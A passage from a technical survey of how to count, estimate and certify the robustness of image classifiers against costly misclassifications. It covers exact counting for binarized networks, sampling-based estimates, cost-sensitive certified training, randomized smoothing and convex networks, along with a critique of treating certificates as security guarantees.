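Many of the other networks were also inaccurate. Accuracy on the test images ranged from 12 to 88 per cent across all twelve, and only the two with 784 inputs exceeded 81 per cent. The experiments show what the method can count, but provide little evidence about how robust a network good enough for practical use would be.

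Larger networks may look more robust than smaller ones at the same number of pixel flips partly because the flips change a smaller share of the image. Four flips change 4 per cent of a 100-pixel image but only about 0.5 per cent of a 784-pixel one.

The ten images are also a small sample, with one per digit. P8's counts for this 9 may differ greatly from its counts for another 9, so they don't estimate how often the network confuses 9s with 4s in general.

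P8 also misclassified six of its ten images with no pixels changed, so a high count for those images partly reflects an ordinary mistake. The network can still classify most of the neighbours of a misclassified image correctly. Within two pixel flips of one misclassified 7, it correctly classifies 2,878 of the 5,051 images as a 7.

### Later counting tools

The 2023 paper introduces a successor, BNNQuanalyst, which can split the work of building the diagrams among several processor threads. With 39 threads, counting over all images for the 36-input network took 111 seconds, compared with about three hours for the single-threaded version. The count for the 64-input network still ran out of time.

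Zhang and colleagues also tested the new tool on regions around images of digits and clothing, with 120 cases at each distance. With up to four flips, the parallel version completed 119 cases and the single-threaded version completed 108. With up to five, they completed 95 and 69. More threads helped with large problems but slowed down some small ones, because coordinating them took time.

Both versions are much faster than an earlier method that builds the diagram by repeatedly querying the network as a black box. One comparison used a drawing of a smile as the image and a network with only five hidden units, trained to tell 0s from 8s. With up to five flips, the earlier method took more than seven hours, while BNNQuanalyst took about a tenth of a second.

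The 2023 paper counts an answer as wrong if it differs from the network's answer on the unchanged image, rather than from the image's true class as in the 2021 paper. This change can reverse the meaning of a count when the network misclassifies the unchanged image.

P8's picture of a 5 from the 2021 paper shows the problem. Of the 5,051 images within two flips of it, the network reads 4,721 as a 3, 293 as a 5 and 37 as an 8. It also misreads the unchanged picture, probably as a 3. The 2021 definition gives 4,758 errors, or 94 per cent. If the network does read the unchanged picture as a 3, the 2023 definition gives only 330 errors, or 7 per cent, and 293 of these are correct answers. A designer who wants to prevent serious errors should therefore count errors against the true class, or first check that the network reads the unchanged image correctly.

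Exact counts, like proofs, can be wrong if the program that produces them is faulty. The counts for all classes should add up to the size of the region, as they do in the table for the 9, but this check would not reveal that the tool had put some images in the wrong class. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) argues that earlier methods either can't handle large enough problems or risk giving wrong results. It proposes a method meant to address both weaknesses, for yes-or-no verification as well as counting.

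Researchers have also begun to count inputs for networks whose weights and signals can take more than two values. One approach follows the network's calculation for all inputs at once, splits it into cases wherever a unit could behave in different ways, and counts the inputs in each case. This could make counting useful for many more devices, since networks with a few bits per number are usually more accurate than binarized ones. However, counting is harder for these networks because each extra bit doubles the number of values a weight or signal can take, and a unit's output no longer depends only on how many of its inputs match their weights.

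## Estimating the count when exact counting is too slow

BDD4BNN works only on binarized networks and becomes too slow as regions grow. For other networks and larger regions, researchers estimate the target count. Their methods differ in their guarantees, and especially in how well they handle a target class that the network rarely outputs.

### Why counting is hard

Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, proved that counting the inputs of a binarized network that have a given property is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. They showed how to turn any formula of a standard kind into a binarized network and a property, so that the number of inputs with the property equals the number of solutions. No known method can quickly count the solutions of every such formula,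 so none can quickly count the inputs for every binarized network. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, proved a similar result for ordinary networks, assuming that each input has a limited number of decimal places.

Estimating can be just as hard in the worst case. A method whose answer is always within a factor of two of the true count must return 0 when the count is 0 and a positive number otherwise. It therefore determines whether the network ever outputs t in the region, which is an NP-complete problem. Baluta and colleagues conclude that no randomised method, including random sampling, can be fast on every network and still guarantee this kind of accuracy, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. The methods below are either slow on some networks or give a weaker guarantee.

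### From a count to a share of volume

When inputs can take any value in a range, the target rate is the share of the region's volume where the output is the target class. In the worked network with two inputs, the output is k in the quarter of the square where x2 is below −0.25, so the target rate for k is 25 per cent.

A share of volume treats all inputs in the region as equally likely. If some are more likely than others, the target rate should be a probability under a stated distribution. Suppose x2 follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. It then falls below −0.25 only about 0.6 per cent of the time, so the rate is about forty times lower for the same network and region. A published rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which distribution was used.

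### NPAQ: sorting the solutions into buckets

Baluta and colleagues' tool, NPAQ, translates a binarized network and a property into one logical formula. For a target count, the property is that an image differs from the original in at most r pixels and that the network classifies it as t. The formula also contains variables for the network's internal signals, so NPAQ counts only distinct settings of the input pixels. Otherwise, it might count the same image several times.

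An approximate counter then uses a random rule to sort the solutions into buckets of roughly equal size. A solver lists every solution in one bucket, and the counter multiplies their number by the number of buckets. For example, the network P8 classifies 411,798 images as a 4 out of all those within four flips of its picture of a 9. With 1,024 buckets, each would hold about 402 of these images, and a bucket with exactly 402 would give an estimate of 411,648. The counter repeats the process with new random rules and takes the median estimate, so one unusual bucket doesn't determine the result.

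The user chooses an error ε (here a permitted error in the count, not a change in brightness) and a risk δ. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the estimate then satisfies

true count / (1 + ε) ≤ estimate ≤ (1 + ε) × true count

With ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, the estimate should be within a factor of 1.8 of the true count at least 80 per cent of the time. The factor is the same for rare and common targets. P8 classifies 22 of the images within four flips of the 9 as a 3, so the estimate for 3 should be between 13 and 39.

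An estimated count that is off by a factor of 1.8 can still be too imprecise for comparing harms. By the exact counts within three flips of the 9, the errors into 0 do more total harm than the errors into 4 if each error into 0 is more than about 11 times as harmful as each error into 4. If the two estimates are off by a factor of 1.8 in opposite directions, this break-even figure could come out as low as about 3.4 or as high as about 35.

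NPAQ already handles one kind of target count, for trojaned networks. An attacker has trained such a network to give a chosen answer whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. Baluta and colleagues fix the trigger's pixels, let the others vary, and count the inputs that get this answer. They found that the attack's success rate on test images can differ significantly from its rate over all inputs with the trigger. But most of those inputs are meaningless noise, so the test images may better indicate what an attacker would achieve in practice.

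They tested 84 networks with between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters. NPAQ solved 97.1 per cent of the 1,056 resulting problems within 24 hours each.

### How accurate NPAQ was

Zhang and colleagues compared NPAQ's estimates with their own exact counts for 120 regions, using ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. NPAQ timed out on five. Of the other 115 estimates, 89 fell within the guaranteed range, which is 77 per cent compared with the guaranteed 80 per cent. Another 19 were too high and 7 were too low.

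This small shortfall could easily be chance, since a tool that was right 80 per cent of the time would get 92 of 115 right on average, give or take about four. But the safe distances that Zhang and colleagues published for the same images imply that 36 of the 115 regions contained no errors. Those regions are easy cases, because the solver finds no solution and there is nothing to estimate. If NPAQ got all 36 right, only 53 of the other 79 estimates were in range, or 67 per cent, and a tool that was right 80 per cent of the time would rarely do that badly. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the shortfall. It may come from a bug, or the two tools may have counted slightly different things, for example on images that the network misclassifies even before they are changed.

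BDD4BNN was also 5 to 1,340 times faster on average, depending on the network and the number of flips. Exact counting was therefore the better choice for regions of up to four flips around one image.

### Splitting the region into boxes

Marzari and colleagues' exact method works on ordinary networks and needs only a verifier that answers yes or no. To measure the target rate in a box of inputs, the method uses the verifier to check whether the network classifies any input in the box as t, and then whether it classifies any as something else. The target rate is 0 if the network classifies no input as t, and 100 per cent if it classifies every input as t. Otherwise, the method cuts the box in half and repeats both checks on each half.

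In the worked network, with k as the target, the whole square contains some inputs classified as k and some that are not. A cut at x2 = 0 leaves no k in the upper half. A second cut, at x2 = −0.25, divides the lower half into one part that is always k and one that never is. The inputs classified as k fill a quarter of the square, as before. The method finishes quickly here because the boundary runs parallel to the sides of the square. A slanted boundary would pass through some boxes after every cut, so the method would have to continue until the boxes were as small as the smallest step between inputs.

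The number of boxes therefore grows quickly. For three networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, the exact method took between 196 and 234 minutes. With five inputs, it did not finish within 24 hours.

Marzari and colleagues' faster method, CountingProVe, samples some inputs that the network classifies as t, cuts the box so that about half of them lie on each side, and keeps one side at random. It repeats this until the remaining box is small enough for exact counting. Suppose that after two cuts the box has 20 per cent of the region's volume, and the network classifies 10 per cent of the box as t. Target inputs in the box then make up 2 per cent of the region. If each cut halved the target inputs, the box holds a quarter of them, so the estimated target rate for the whole region is 8 per cent.

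The estimate is right on average even if the cuts are uneven, because every target input has a one in two chance of surviving each cut, wherever the cut falls. Uneven cuts do make single estimates less reliable, so CountingProVe divides each estimate by 2^β and takes the lowest of several runs as its lower limit on the rate. With β = 0.02, the chance that a single run exceeds the true rate is at most 2^−0.02, or 98.6 per cent, which is almost no guarantee. But the lower limit is wrong only if every run is too high, and with 350 runs the chance of that is at most 2^−7, or 0.8 per cent.

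Running the method on the opposite property, "not classified as t", gives an upper limit with the same risk of being wrong. Marzari and colleagues state a confidence of at least 99 per cent for the two limits together. But their proof covers each limit separately, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be up to 1.6 per cent.

### ε-ProVe: finding the safe boxes

A rate doesn't show where in the region the errors are. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues therefore built ε-ProVe, which lists the boxes where errors are absent or rare. For each box, ε-ProVe runs the network on 3,500 random inputs instead of using the verifier's two questions. It marks the box as safe if none of the inputs gets the answer t, and as unsafe if all of them do. Otherwise it cuts the box in half, and it stops cutting when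 the sides of a box reach a chosen minimum length.

The guarantee uses a 1942 result by the statistician Samuel Wilks. If the safe share of a box is below R, the chance that n random inputs from it are all safe is below R^n. With R = 99.5 per cent and n = 3,500, that bound is about 2 in 100 million. Even with 10,000 boxes, ε-ProVe therefore guarantees with 99.9 per cent confidence that every box it marks as safe is at least 99.5 per cent safe.

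Up to 0.5 per cent of a "safe" box may be target inputs, which is a lot for a dangerous error. If target inputs were as rare in a box as the images that P8 classifies as a 3, a sample of 3,500 would contain none about 98 per cent of the time, and ε-ProVe would mark the box as safe.

Marzari and colleagues also prove that ε-ProVe finds most of the safe volume, provided that this volume isn't too scattered. But the theorem holds only if R is above 1 − ε^d, where ε is now the minimum side length and d is the number of inputs. With R at 99.5 per cent and five inputs, the minimum side length would have to be more than a third of the region's width, and the theorem then gives no useful guarantee. ε-ProVe did much better in practice. On an aircraft network with five inputs, it marked 97.47 per cent of the region as safe, while the safe share estimated from a million random draws was 99.25 per cent.

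One test of ε-ProVe was close to a per-target requirement. A network that steers a robot picks one of five actions, and the property forbids one unsafe action in a dangerous situation, such as an obstacle straight ahead. For one such network, ε-ProVe marked the whole region as safe, and a conventional verifier confirmed this result.

### Random sampling

The simplest way to estimate a target rate is to draw inputs at random, run the network on each, and record how often it outputs t. This works very well for common targets. P8 classifies about 10.1 per cent of the images within four flips of the 9 as a 4. With 10,000 draws, the estimate would fall between about 9.5 and 10.7 per cent in 95 per cent of cases, which is far more precise than a factor of 1.8.

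The table below compares the methods on two networks from Marzari and colleagues' papers. It gives the share of inputs that violate the property, or for ε-ProVe the share not marked as safe. The times come from two different computers. For the aircraft network, the property is that "clear of conflict" must not get the highest score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. These networks pick the output with the lowest score, so this isn't a per-target property. The methods work the same way for per-target properties.

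| Method | Network with two inputs | Time | Aircraft network | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact splitting | 20.78% | 234 min | No result | 24 hours |
| CountingProVe | 19.7% to 22.6% | 42 min | 0.45% to 5.01% | 246 min |
| ε-ProVe | 21.50% | 0.4 s | 2.53% | 26.9 s |
| A million random draws | Not reported | | 0.75% | 0.6 s |

On the aircraft network, random sampling was the fastest and most precise method, with a margin of error of about 0.02 percentage points. Designers who only want to know a rate of this size have little reason to use CountingProVe. ε-ProVe is still useful if they also want to know where the errors are.

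Sampling works less well for rare targets. The 22 images that P8 reads as a 3 are among 4,087,976 in the region, a rate p of about 0.00054 per cent. The chance that n draws miss all of them is

(1 − p)^n

For 100,000 draws this is about 58 per cent. A 95 per cent chance of at least one hit takes about 557,000 draws.

The same formula gives a limit on the rate when no draw hits the target. If the true rate were 3/n, the chance of n draws without a hit would be about 5 per cent. After n such draws, we can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below roughly 3/n. For 100,000 draws the limit is 0.003 per cent, which in this region still allows about 122 target images. (Wilks's result is the same calculation, with R as the safe share.)

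The 3/n limit never reaches zero, so sampling can't prove that a target is unreachable. Getting the limit below one image's share of this region would take more than 12 million draws, three times the number of images, so running the network on every image would take less computation. But the limit doesn't depend on the size of the region, so a million draws without a hit give the same limit for 4 million images as for 3^784, where checking every image is impossible.

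### Rare events

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applies multilevel splitting to rare errors. This method estimates a very small probability as a product of larger ones. The lead of the target class t is its score minus the highest score of any other class, so the network answers t when the lead is positive. In an invented example, 10 per cent of random inputs have a lead above −10, 10 per cent of those have a lead above −8, and so on through six levels, the last at zero. The target rate is then 0.1^6, or one in a million.

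To find inputs at the next level, the method copies inputs that have passed the current level and changes them slightly at random, rejecting any change that takes the lead below the current level. With 1,000 inputs per level and 20 small changes to each, the example takes roughly 120,000 runs of the network. Ordinary sampling would need about three million draws for a 95 per cent chance of at least one hit.

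This method works best if t's lead rises gradually towards the target inputs. If those inputs lie in a small isolated pocket, with no rise in t's lead around it, the method may never find them, and its estimate will then be too low without any warning. Very different estimates from repeated runs are a sign of this problem, but runs that agree may all have missed the same pocket.

### Score limits instead of samples

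The preimage of t is the set of all inputs that a network classifies as t. Preimage approximation encloses this set using the same limits on scores that verifiers calculate. Suppose the limits prove that the network always answers t in 20 per cent of a region and never does in another 70 per cent. The target rate is then certainly between 20 and 30 per cent, and splitting the undecided 10 per cent can narrow the range. The limits hold for every input, so the range accounts for even rare pockets of inputs classified as t. Marzari and colleagues mention a 2022 method by Yang and colleagues that finds unsafe regions in this way, and note that calculating such limits can be demanding.

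*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) uses sampling to tighten the limits. Its method, PT-LiRPA, runs 350,000 random inputs from the region through the network and records the lowest and highest value at each unit. It widens these ranges slightly to allow for extremes the sample missed, then uses them in ordinary bound propagation. The ranges are usually narrower than the guaranteed ones, so the straight lines that enclose each ReLU fit more closely and the verifier needs fewer splits.

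They added PT-LiRPA to α,β-CROWN and tested it on problems from the 2022 and 2023 verification competitions. On 24 problems with an image network of 17 convolutional layers, the standard verifier took 1,430 seconds and left six undecided, while the version with PT-LiRPA decided all 24 in 426 seconds. On 72 problems with networks of about 45,000 units and 363,000 parameters, PT-LiRPA reduced the undecided cases from two to none. These networks are far larger than those the counting methods above handled, although the 72 problems had only 16 inputs each. The tests covered local robustness, but the same method could check y's lead over a single target.

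Marzari and colleagues state a confidence of at least 99 per cent in each "robust" answer. This is the chance that the proof is right for the whole region, whereas ε-ProVe's 99.5 per cent is a share of inputs. The confidence figure also relies on an assumption about how the values at each unit behave near their extremes. In their small example, the widened range for the output reached only 18.83, but the true maximum was 18.89. The final limits were still correct because bound propagation made them wide enough.

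### Random faults and attackers

An attacker doesn't draw inputs at random, so an attack can be easy even when the target rate is tiny. Suppose a network takes images of 100 black-and-white pixels and outputs t only when four particular pixels are flipped. Of the 4,087,976 images within four flips of the original, only one is classified as t. But if each of those four flips raises t's score more than any other flip would, an attacker who can see the scores can find that image by trying each remaining pixel, keeping the best flip and repeating, which takes at most 100 + 99 + 98 + 97 = 394 attempts.

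The gap is even larger when every pixel can change a little. Suppose that each of 784 pixels can move y's lead over t up or down by at most 1, and that the lead is 100. An attacker who knows the right direction for each pixel can overturn the lead by changing 101 of them. Random changes mostly cancel out, so their total effect is typically about 16. The chance that they overturn the lead is roughly 3 in 10 billion, so a billion random draws would probably find no change that does so.

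For this reason, target rates are suited to assessing random faults and noise, and proofs to assessing attackers. A high target rate means an attack is easy, since even guessing would work, but an attack can also be easy when the rate is low. When a network is too large for a proof, a strong targeted attack tests its resistance to attackers better than a million random draws.

A failed proof can be just as misleading for random faults. Marzari and colleagues point out that the bad input might almost never occur. A designer worried about sensor noise needs to know how often it would occur, which depends on how often the system runs. If a camera took 30 pictures a second, each with independent random damage, a target rate of 0.00054 per cent would mean an error about every 1.7 hours.

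The sampled damage also has to resemble the real damage. Independent pixel flips are a reasonable model for a faulty memory chip, but not for fog, dirt or glare. Random sampling works unchanged with recorded or simulated examples of such damage. NPAQ, by contrast, gives every input equal weight, and Baluta and colleagues leave weighted counts to future work.

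## Training and certifying against the costly confusions

A proof or a count describes an already trained network. If it shows that small changes to an image can make the network read too many red lights as green, the designer needs a different network. Zhang and Evans use the cost matrix to direct training at the harmful errors. They argue that training a network to resist every error equally uses much of its capacity on errors that do little harm.

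### Adding the costs to the loss

Training adjusts a network to lower a number called the loss, which is high when the network does badly on the training examples. For each training image of class y and each costly target t, Zhang and Evans use a form of bound propagation to calculate J_t, a guaranteed minimum for y's margin over t anywhere in the perturbation region. If J_t is positive, no permitted change can make t outscore y. The penalty for the image is

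log(1 + Σ over costly targets t of C(y,t) × exp(−J_t))

The full loss is the ordinary classification loss on unaltered images plus α times the average penalties of the classes, where α sets how much robustness counts. Targets with zero cost add nothing to the penalty.

Suppose the guaranteed margin for a red light is 1 over yellow and 2 over green, and that mistaking red for yellow has a cost of 20 and mistaking it for green has a cost of 100. The penalty is about 3.09. Raising the margin over yellow by 3 would lower the penalty to 2.70, while raising the margin over green by 3 would lower it to 2.20. When the two margins are equal, training pushes five times as hard to raise the margin over green as the margin over yellow. It pushes equally hard on both when the margin over green is larger by the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.6.

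Zhang and Evans report the robust error (the share of images with at least one costly target that their method can't rule out) and the robust cost (the average total cost of the targets it can't rule out).

They compared their training with uniform training on handwritten digits, where each pixel's brightness (on a scale from 0 to 1) could change by up to 0.2, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, where the limit was 2/255. The table gives the robust error for some of the errors they tried to prevent, with a separate network for each row.

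| Errors to prevent | Uniform training | Cost-sensitive training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 read as 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| Any other digit read as 1 | 2.23% | 0.14% |
| 8 read as any other digit | 22.28% | 5.75% |
| The ten most vulnerable pairs of digits | 11.14% | 7.02% |
| Any error on an even digit | 13.13% | 9.44% |
| Frog read as bird | 19.90% | 1.20% |
| Dog read as anything else | 57.20% | 28.90% |
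| Any animal read as any vehicle | 16.67% | 7.42% |

The gains are largest when training is meant to prevent only a few kinds of error. When the aim was to keep other digits from being read as 1, the number of images without a proof against that error fell from 198 to 12 out of 8,865. The robust error fell by less than a third when training was meant to prevent confusions in half of all the class pairs.

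Graded costs also lowered the robust cost. In the main version of the cheque-forging test, where reading a digit as a smaller one carried no cost, it fell from 2.245 to 0.947. On the photographs, Zhang and Evans made reading a vehicle as an animal ten times as costly as reading it as another vehicle, and the robust cost fell from 4.183 to 3.095.

Accuracy barely changed on unaltered digits and improved on unaltered photographs. The uniformly trained network misclassified 31.80 per cent of the photographs, while the cost-sensitive networks misclassified between 24.80 and 31.55 per cent. This fits the idea that resisting harmless errors uses up a network's capacity. But the uniform loss had no separate term for unaltered images, so some of the improvement may come from adding that term rather than from the costs.

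Uniform training has also improved since 2018. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned four methods on the same photographs. With changes of up to 2/255, the best networks classified about 80 per cent of unaltered images correctly and were proved locally robust on about 64 per cent. With changes of up to 8/255, the figures were about 55 and 35 per cent, and the oldest of the four methods did roughly as well as the newest. All these figures are somewhat too high because Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings on the test images, as is common in the field. When they chose them on separate images, the results were worse.

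These newer methods also penalise low guaranteed margins, so a designer could add the costs in the same place. The gains may be smaller than those in the table, because the uniform networks used as the baseline are now better.

### Certifying by majority vote

Bound propagation becomes too loose or too slow for large networks. Randomized smoothing avoids bound propagation by treating the network as a black box. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel of each, runs the network on them and returns the class with the most votes. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, which is the network and the vote together, not to the network alone.

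The guarantee holds because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap and the vote shares can't change much. Let the noise be normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and let Φ⁻¹(p) be the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.98) is about 2.05. If the image changes by a straight-line distance r, then Φ⁻¹ of each class's vote share changes by at most r/σ.

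In the worst case, the source class loses votes and a rival gains them at this maximum rate. They can't draw level before

r = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p_y) − Φ⁻¹(p_rival))

where p_y and p_rival are their shares on the unchanged image. The ordinary certified radius uses the runner-up as the rival, since it is the first class that could catch up.

Xin and colleagues instead use the costly target, or the one with the largest share if there are several. They prove that the radius against one target is at least as large as the radius against any group containing it, which is at least as large as the ordinary radius. All three radii are zero when the smoothed classifier misclassifies the image.

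Suppose σ is 0.5 and the source class gets 70 per cent of the votes, a harmless runner-up 25 per cent, another harmless class 3 per cent and the harmful target 2 per cent.

- The ordinary radius is 0.25 × (0.524 + 0.674), or about 0.30.
- The radius against the costly target is 0.25 × (0.524 + 2.054), or about 0.64.

Between these two distances, the answer may change to the runner-up, but it can't change to the target. At a distance of 0.30, the source class and the runner-up could each have about 47 per cent of the votes, while the target could have at most about 7 per cent.

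The formula applies condition (b) to vote shares, so it guarantees that the source class beats the target. Condition (a), that the target doesn't win, holds to a slightly larger distance. With four classes, a winner needs at least a quarter of the votes, and the target can't reach a quarter until the distance is about 0.69.

### Estimating the votes

The exact vote shares are unknown because they are averages over infinitely many noisy copies, so the program counts votes on a finite sample and allows for sampling error. The usual method calculates a lower limit for the leading class's share and assumes all the other votes go to one rival. In the example, that assumption would reduce the ordinary radius to 0.26 even if the 70 per cent were exact.

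For the cost-sensitive radius, Xin and colleagues also calculate an upper limit on the costly target's share. They split the permitted risk of error, also written α, equally between the two limits. With 10,000 noisy copies and a total risk of 0.1 per cent, the radius of 0.64 in the example would shrink to about 0.61.

Xin and colleagues' program calculates the radius both ways and returns the larger. On a network with ordinary noise training, the usual method gave the larger radius for only 0.9 per cent of images when pictures of cats had one costly target, and for 22.1 per cent when all nine wrong classes were targets. The proof that each radius is correct with a confidence of 1 − α doesn't quite cover the larger of the two, because either can be wrong. By the same kind of argument, the risk that the larger radius is wrong could be up to 1.5 times α, which matters little if α is small.

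The vote also makes the system slower, since each answer needs hundreds or thousands of runs of the network. The answer is also random, so if the shares of two classes are close, classifying the same image again may give a different answer.

### Training for a larger radius

A certificate can't help if the costly target already gets many votes. Xin and colleagues therefore use a method called Margin-CS to train the network to have larger certified radii against costly errors. They can't use vote counts in the loss, because a tiny adjustment to the network usually changes no votes and so provides no gradient for training. They instead use the network's predicted probabilities, averaged over noisy copies of the input.

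The loss adds a penalty, multiplied by the cost of the error, when an image's radius against a costly target lies between zero and a chosen threshold. Images with larger radii are already robust enough, and the ordinary classification term handles images that the network misclassifies. A separate threshold applies to images from classes with no costly target.

The next table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images in the costly classes that have a certified radius above 0.5 against the listed errors, with σ = 0.5. Xin and colleagues compared Margin-CS with four uniform training methods, and with versions of three of them that gave more weight to images from the costly classes.

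| Errors to prevent | Best uniform method | Best weighted method | Margin-CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class into one target | 58.0% | 80.4% | 92.4% |
| One class into several targets | 45.2% | 75.3% | 80.4% |
| One class into any other | 27.3% | 53.5% | 54.8% |
| Several classes into any other | 30.2% | 43.3% | 46.8% |

Margin-CS did much better than every uniform method, but for errors from one class into any other, it did only slightly better than weighting. Most of the gain there came from giving the class more weight, which is a much simpler change. Margin-CS's advantage was clearest with a single target class. There was less room for improvement on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, where Margin-CS reached 94.7 per cent for one pair of classes, compared with 90.2 for the best uniform method.

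They also tested skin-lesion images from the HAM10k collection, treating a missed malignant lesion as ten times as costly as a benign one labelled malignant. The certified share, which appears to cover only malignant images, rose from 21.1 per cent for the best uniform method to 34.4 per cent. With only two classes, the costly target is always the runner-up and the new radius offers no advantage in principle, so the improvement must come almost entirely from the training. Although its overall accuracy was 83.2 per cent, the smoothed classifier recognised only 41.3 per cent of malignant lesions in unaltered images, so most malignant lesions had no correct prediction to certify.

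On one pair of CIFAR-10 classes, with a smaller radius of 0.25, Margin-CS and the method of Zhang and Evans had similar certified shares, 93.5 and 92.4 per cent, but overall accuracy was 80.9 per cent for Margin-CS and 61.2 per cent for the older method. The older method's guarantees are certain, apart from rounding and program errors, and need no vote, so a designer with a small network may still prefer them.

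### Protecting one class by construction

Another approach is to choose a type of network that makes one direction of error easy to rule out. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) does this for two-class problems where only one class needs protection. In spam filtering, for example, a spammer wants spam to pass as ordinary mail and has no use for the reverse error.

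Their network computes a single score, g, and outputs the protected class when g is positive. The score is a convex function, so its graph curves upwards or runs straight, and a tangent never rises above it. If the tangent at an input is still positive some distance away, the score must be positive there too.

For example, suppose a classifier has one input, x, and the score g(x) = x² − 1, so it predicts the protected class when x is above 1 or below −1. At x = 3, the score is 8 and the slope is 6. The tangent reaches zero after a change of 8/6, or about 1.33, so no smaller change can alter the prediction. The true distance to the boundary is 2, so the certificate is correct but conservative.

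The same argument fails for the other class. A tangent gives only a lower bound on a convex score, so it can prove that the score stays positive but not that it stays negative. For example, at x = 0 the score is −1 and the tangent is flat, but at x = 2 the score is 3.

To make the score convex, Pfrommer and colleagues use ReLU units and allow no negative weights between layers, though weights directly from the input can have either sign. For harder problems, they first transform the image with a simple function whose rate of change has a known limit, and divide the radius by that limit. Computing a radius takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. On pictures of cats and dogs, this took about 0.002 seconds, versus almost 6 seconds for randomized smoothing. When they measured distance as the sum of the absolute changes, their radii were similar to or larger than those of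 the other methods on all four data sets. For straight-line distance and for the largest change in any pixel, their radii were comparable but not the best.

This construction reduces accuracy. Without the initial transformation, the inputs that get the unprotected answer must form a single region with no dents or holes, like the stretch from −1 to 1 in the example. A network of this kind reached only 73.4 per cent accuracy on the cat and dog pictures it was trained on. Pfrommer and colleagues show that a convex network could in theory classify all of these pictures correctly, but leave finding one as an open problem. They also prove that random points become separable in this way when each point has enough coordinates. That result doesn't establish how well such a network would classify new pictures, because separating random points requires no useful knowledge about them.

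The designer can also move the threshold. In the one-input example, if the classifier outputs the protected class whenever g is above −0.5, the radius at x = 3 increases from 1.33 to 1.42. But the classifier then assigns the protected class to inputs between about 0.71 and 1, which it previously assigned to the other class.

For traffic lights, a first network could separate red from everything else, and a second could then tell yellow from green. If the first network certifies "red", the light is safe from being misread as yellow or green. This arrangement can't forbid green while allowing yellow, so it may protect more than necessary.

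### Where the unprotected errors go

Protecting some pairs of classes can weaken others. On pictures of red lights, training can increase red's margin over green in at least two ways. It can raise red's score, which also increases the margin over yellow, or it can lower green's score, which may leave yellow as the easiest wrong answer. The loss used by Zhang and Evans favours neither outcome, because errors with zero cost don't enter the penalty.

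The published results give little evidence of how often this happens. Zhang and Evans map the error for each pair under graded costs, but their tables give the robust error only for the protected pairs. Xin and colleagues report that overall accuracy holds up, but they measure it on unaltered images, so unprotected errors could have become much easier to cause without changing that accuracy.

Overall accuracy can also hide poor accuracy on the target class. A network can avoid misclassifying other digits as 1 by rarely predicting 1. Zhang and Evans trained a network to avoid this error, and it misclassified 3.29 per cent of 10,000 unaltered test digits. Those 329 errors could in principle include more than a quarter of the 1,135 real 1s.

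Whether weaker unprotected pairs matter depends on what an attacker wants. If misreading a red light as yellow is harmless, an attacker who can cause only that error gains nothing. But a cheque forger who can't turn a 1 into a 9 may settle for a 7. With squared differences as costs, the protected error costs 64 and the unprotected one 36. If both were possible before, the robust cost for this digit falls from 100 to 36, or 64 per cent, while the worst single error falls from 64 to 36, or 44 per cent. The second figure better describes the effect on a forger who picks the most profitable change.

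Some attackers can also choose the starting image. Protecting 4 from becoming 9 won't stop a forger from changing a 7 on a cheque into a 9. The designer then needs to protect every other digit from becoming 9, as in the tests where Zhang and Evans protected all sources against one target. If the attacker can only alter the sign at a particular junction, the designer should instead protect that sign's class against every answer that leads to the same harm.

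A proof for red covers every input in the region, so an attacker gains nothing by making the change in two steps, such as red to yellow and then yellow to green, if the total change stays inside the region. To find errors that remain possible, the designer can list the highest cost that the proof can't rule out for each image, and retest all the pairs after training.

### Does a certificate make a system secure?

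Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. Researchers usually describe a certified radius as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which assumes that the system's answer is right. They can check this on a test set, where they know the true class, but a deployed system can't, and the image it receives may already have been altered. If someone has altered an image of a red light so that the system classifies it as green, the certificate may only show that the answer "green" is stable.

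Cullen and colleagues also warn that an attacker can learn from the radii how large a successful change must be, and they recommend showing them only to people with trusted access. An attacker would learn even more from separate radii for each target, including which error is easiest to cause.

They also object that a certificate for one kind of distance may offer little protection under another. The radius of 0.64 in the worked example is a straight-line distance. It allows all 3,072 brightness values in a CIFAR-10 image to change at once by just under 3 levels out of 255, or all the values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph to change by less than half a level. Rotating or shifting an image slightly can change it by far more than this radius.

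Cullen and colleagues consider two replies to their argument. The first is that a partial improvement in security is still an improvement. They accept this, but think that words such as "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other protections. The second is that these methods are for technical users for now, and ease of use can come later. They answer that even technical users need clear limits, and that managers who rely on the results may not understand them.

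Their argument is strongest against treating a certificate as a sign that an incoming image is genuine. It is weaker against using certificates to compare networks on labelled test images, where the true classes are known. If 92.4 per cent of a class's images have a certificate against a costly target on one network and 58.0 per cent do on another, the first network is better protected against that error within the stated distance.

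### Refusing suspicious inputs

A system can also refuse to classify doubtful images. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) bases refusals on how far an attacker can move the scores. A small change to a correctly classified image can't give a wrong answer a large lead, so the system can refuse any answer whose lead is too small.

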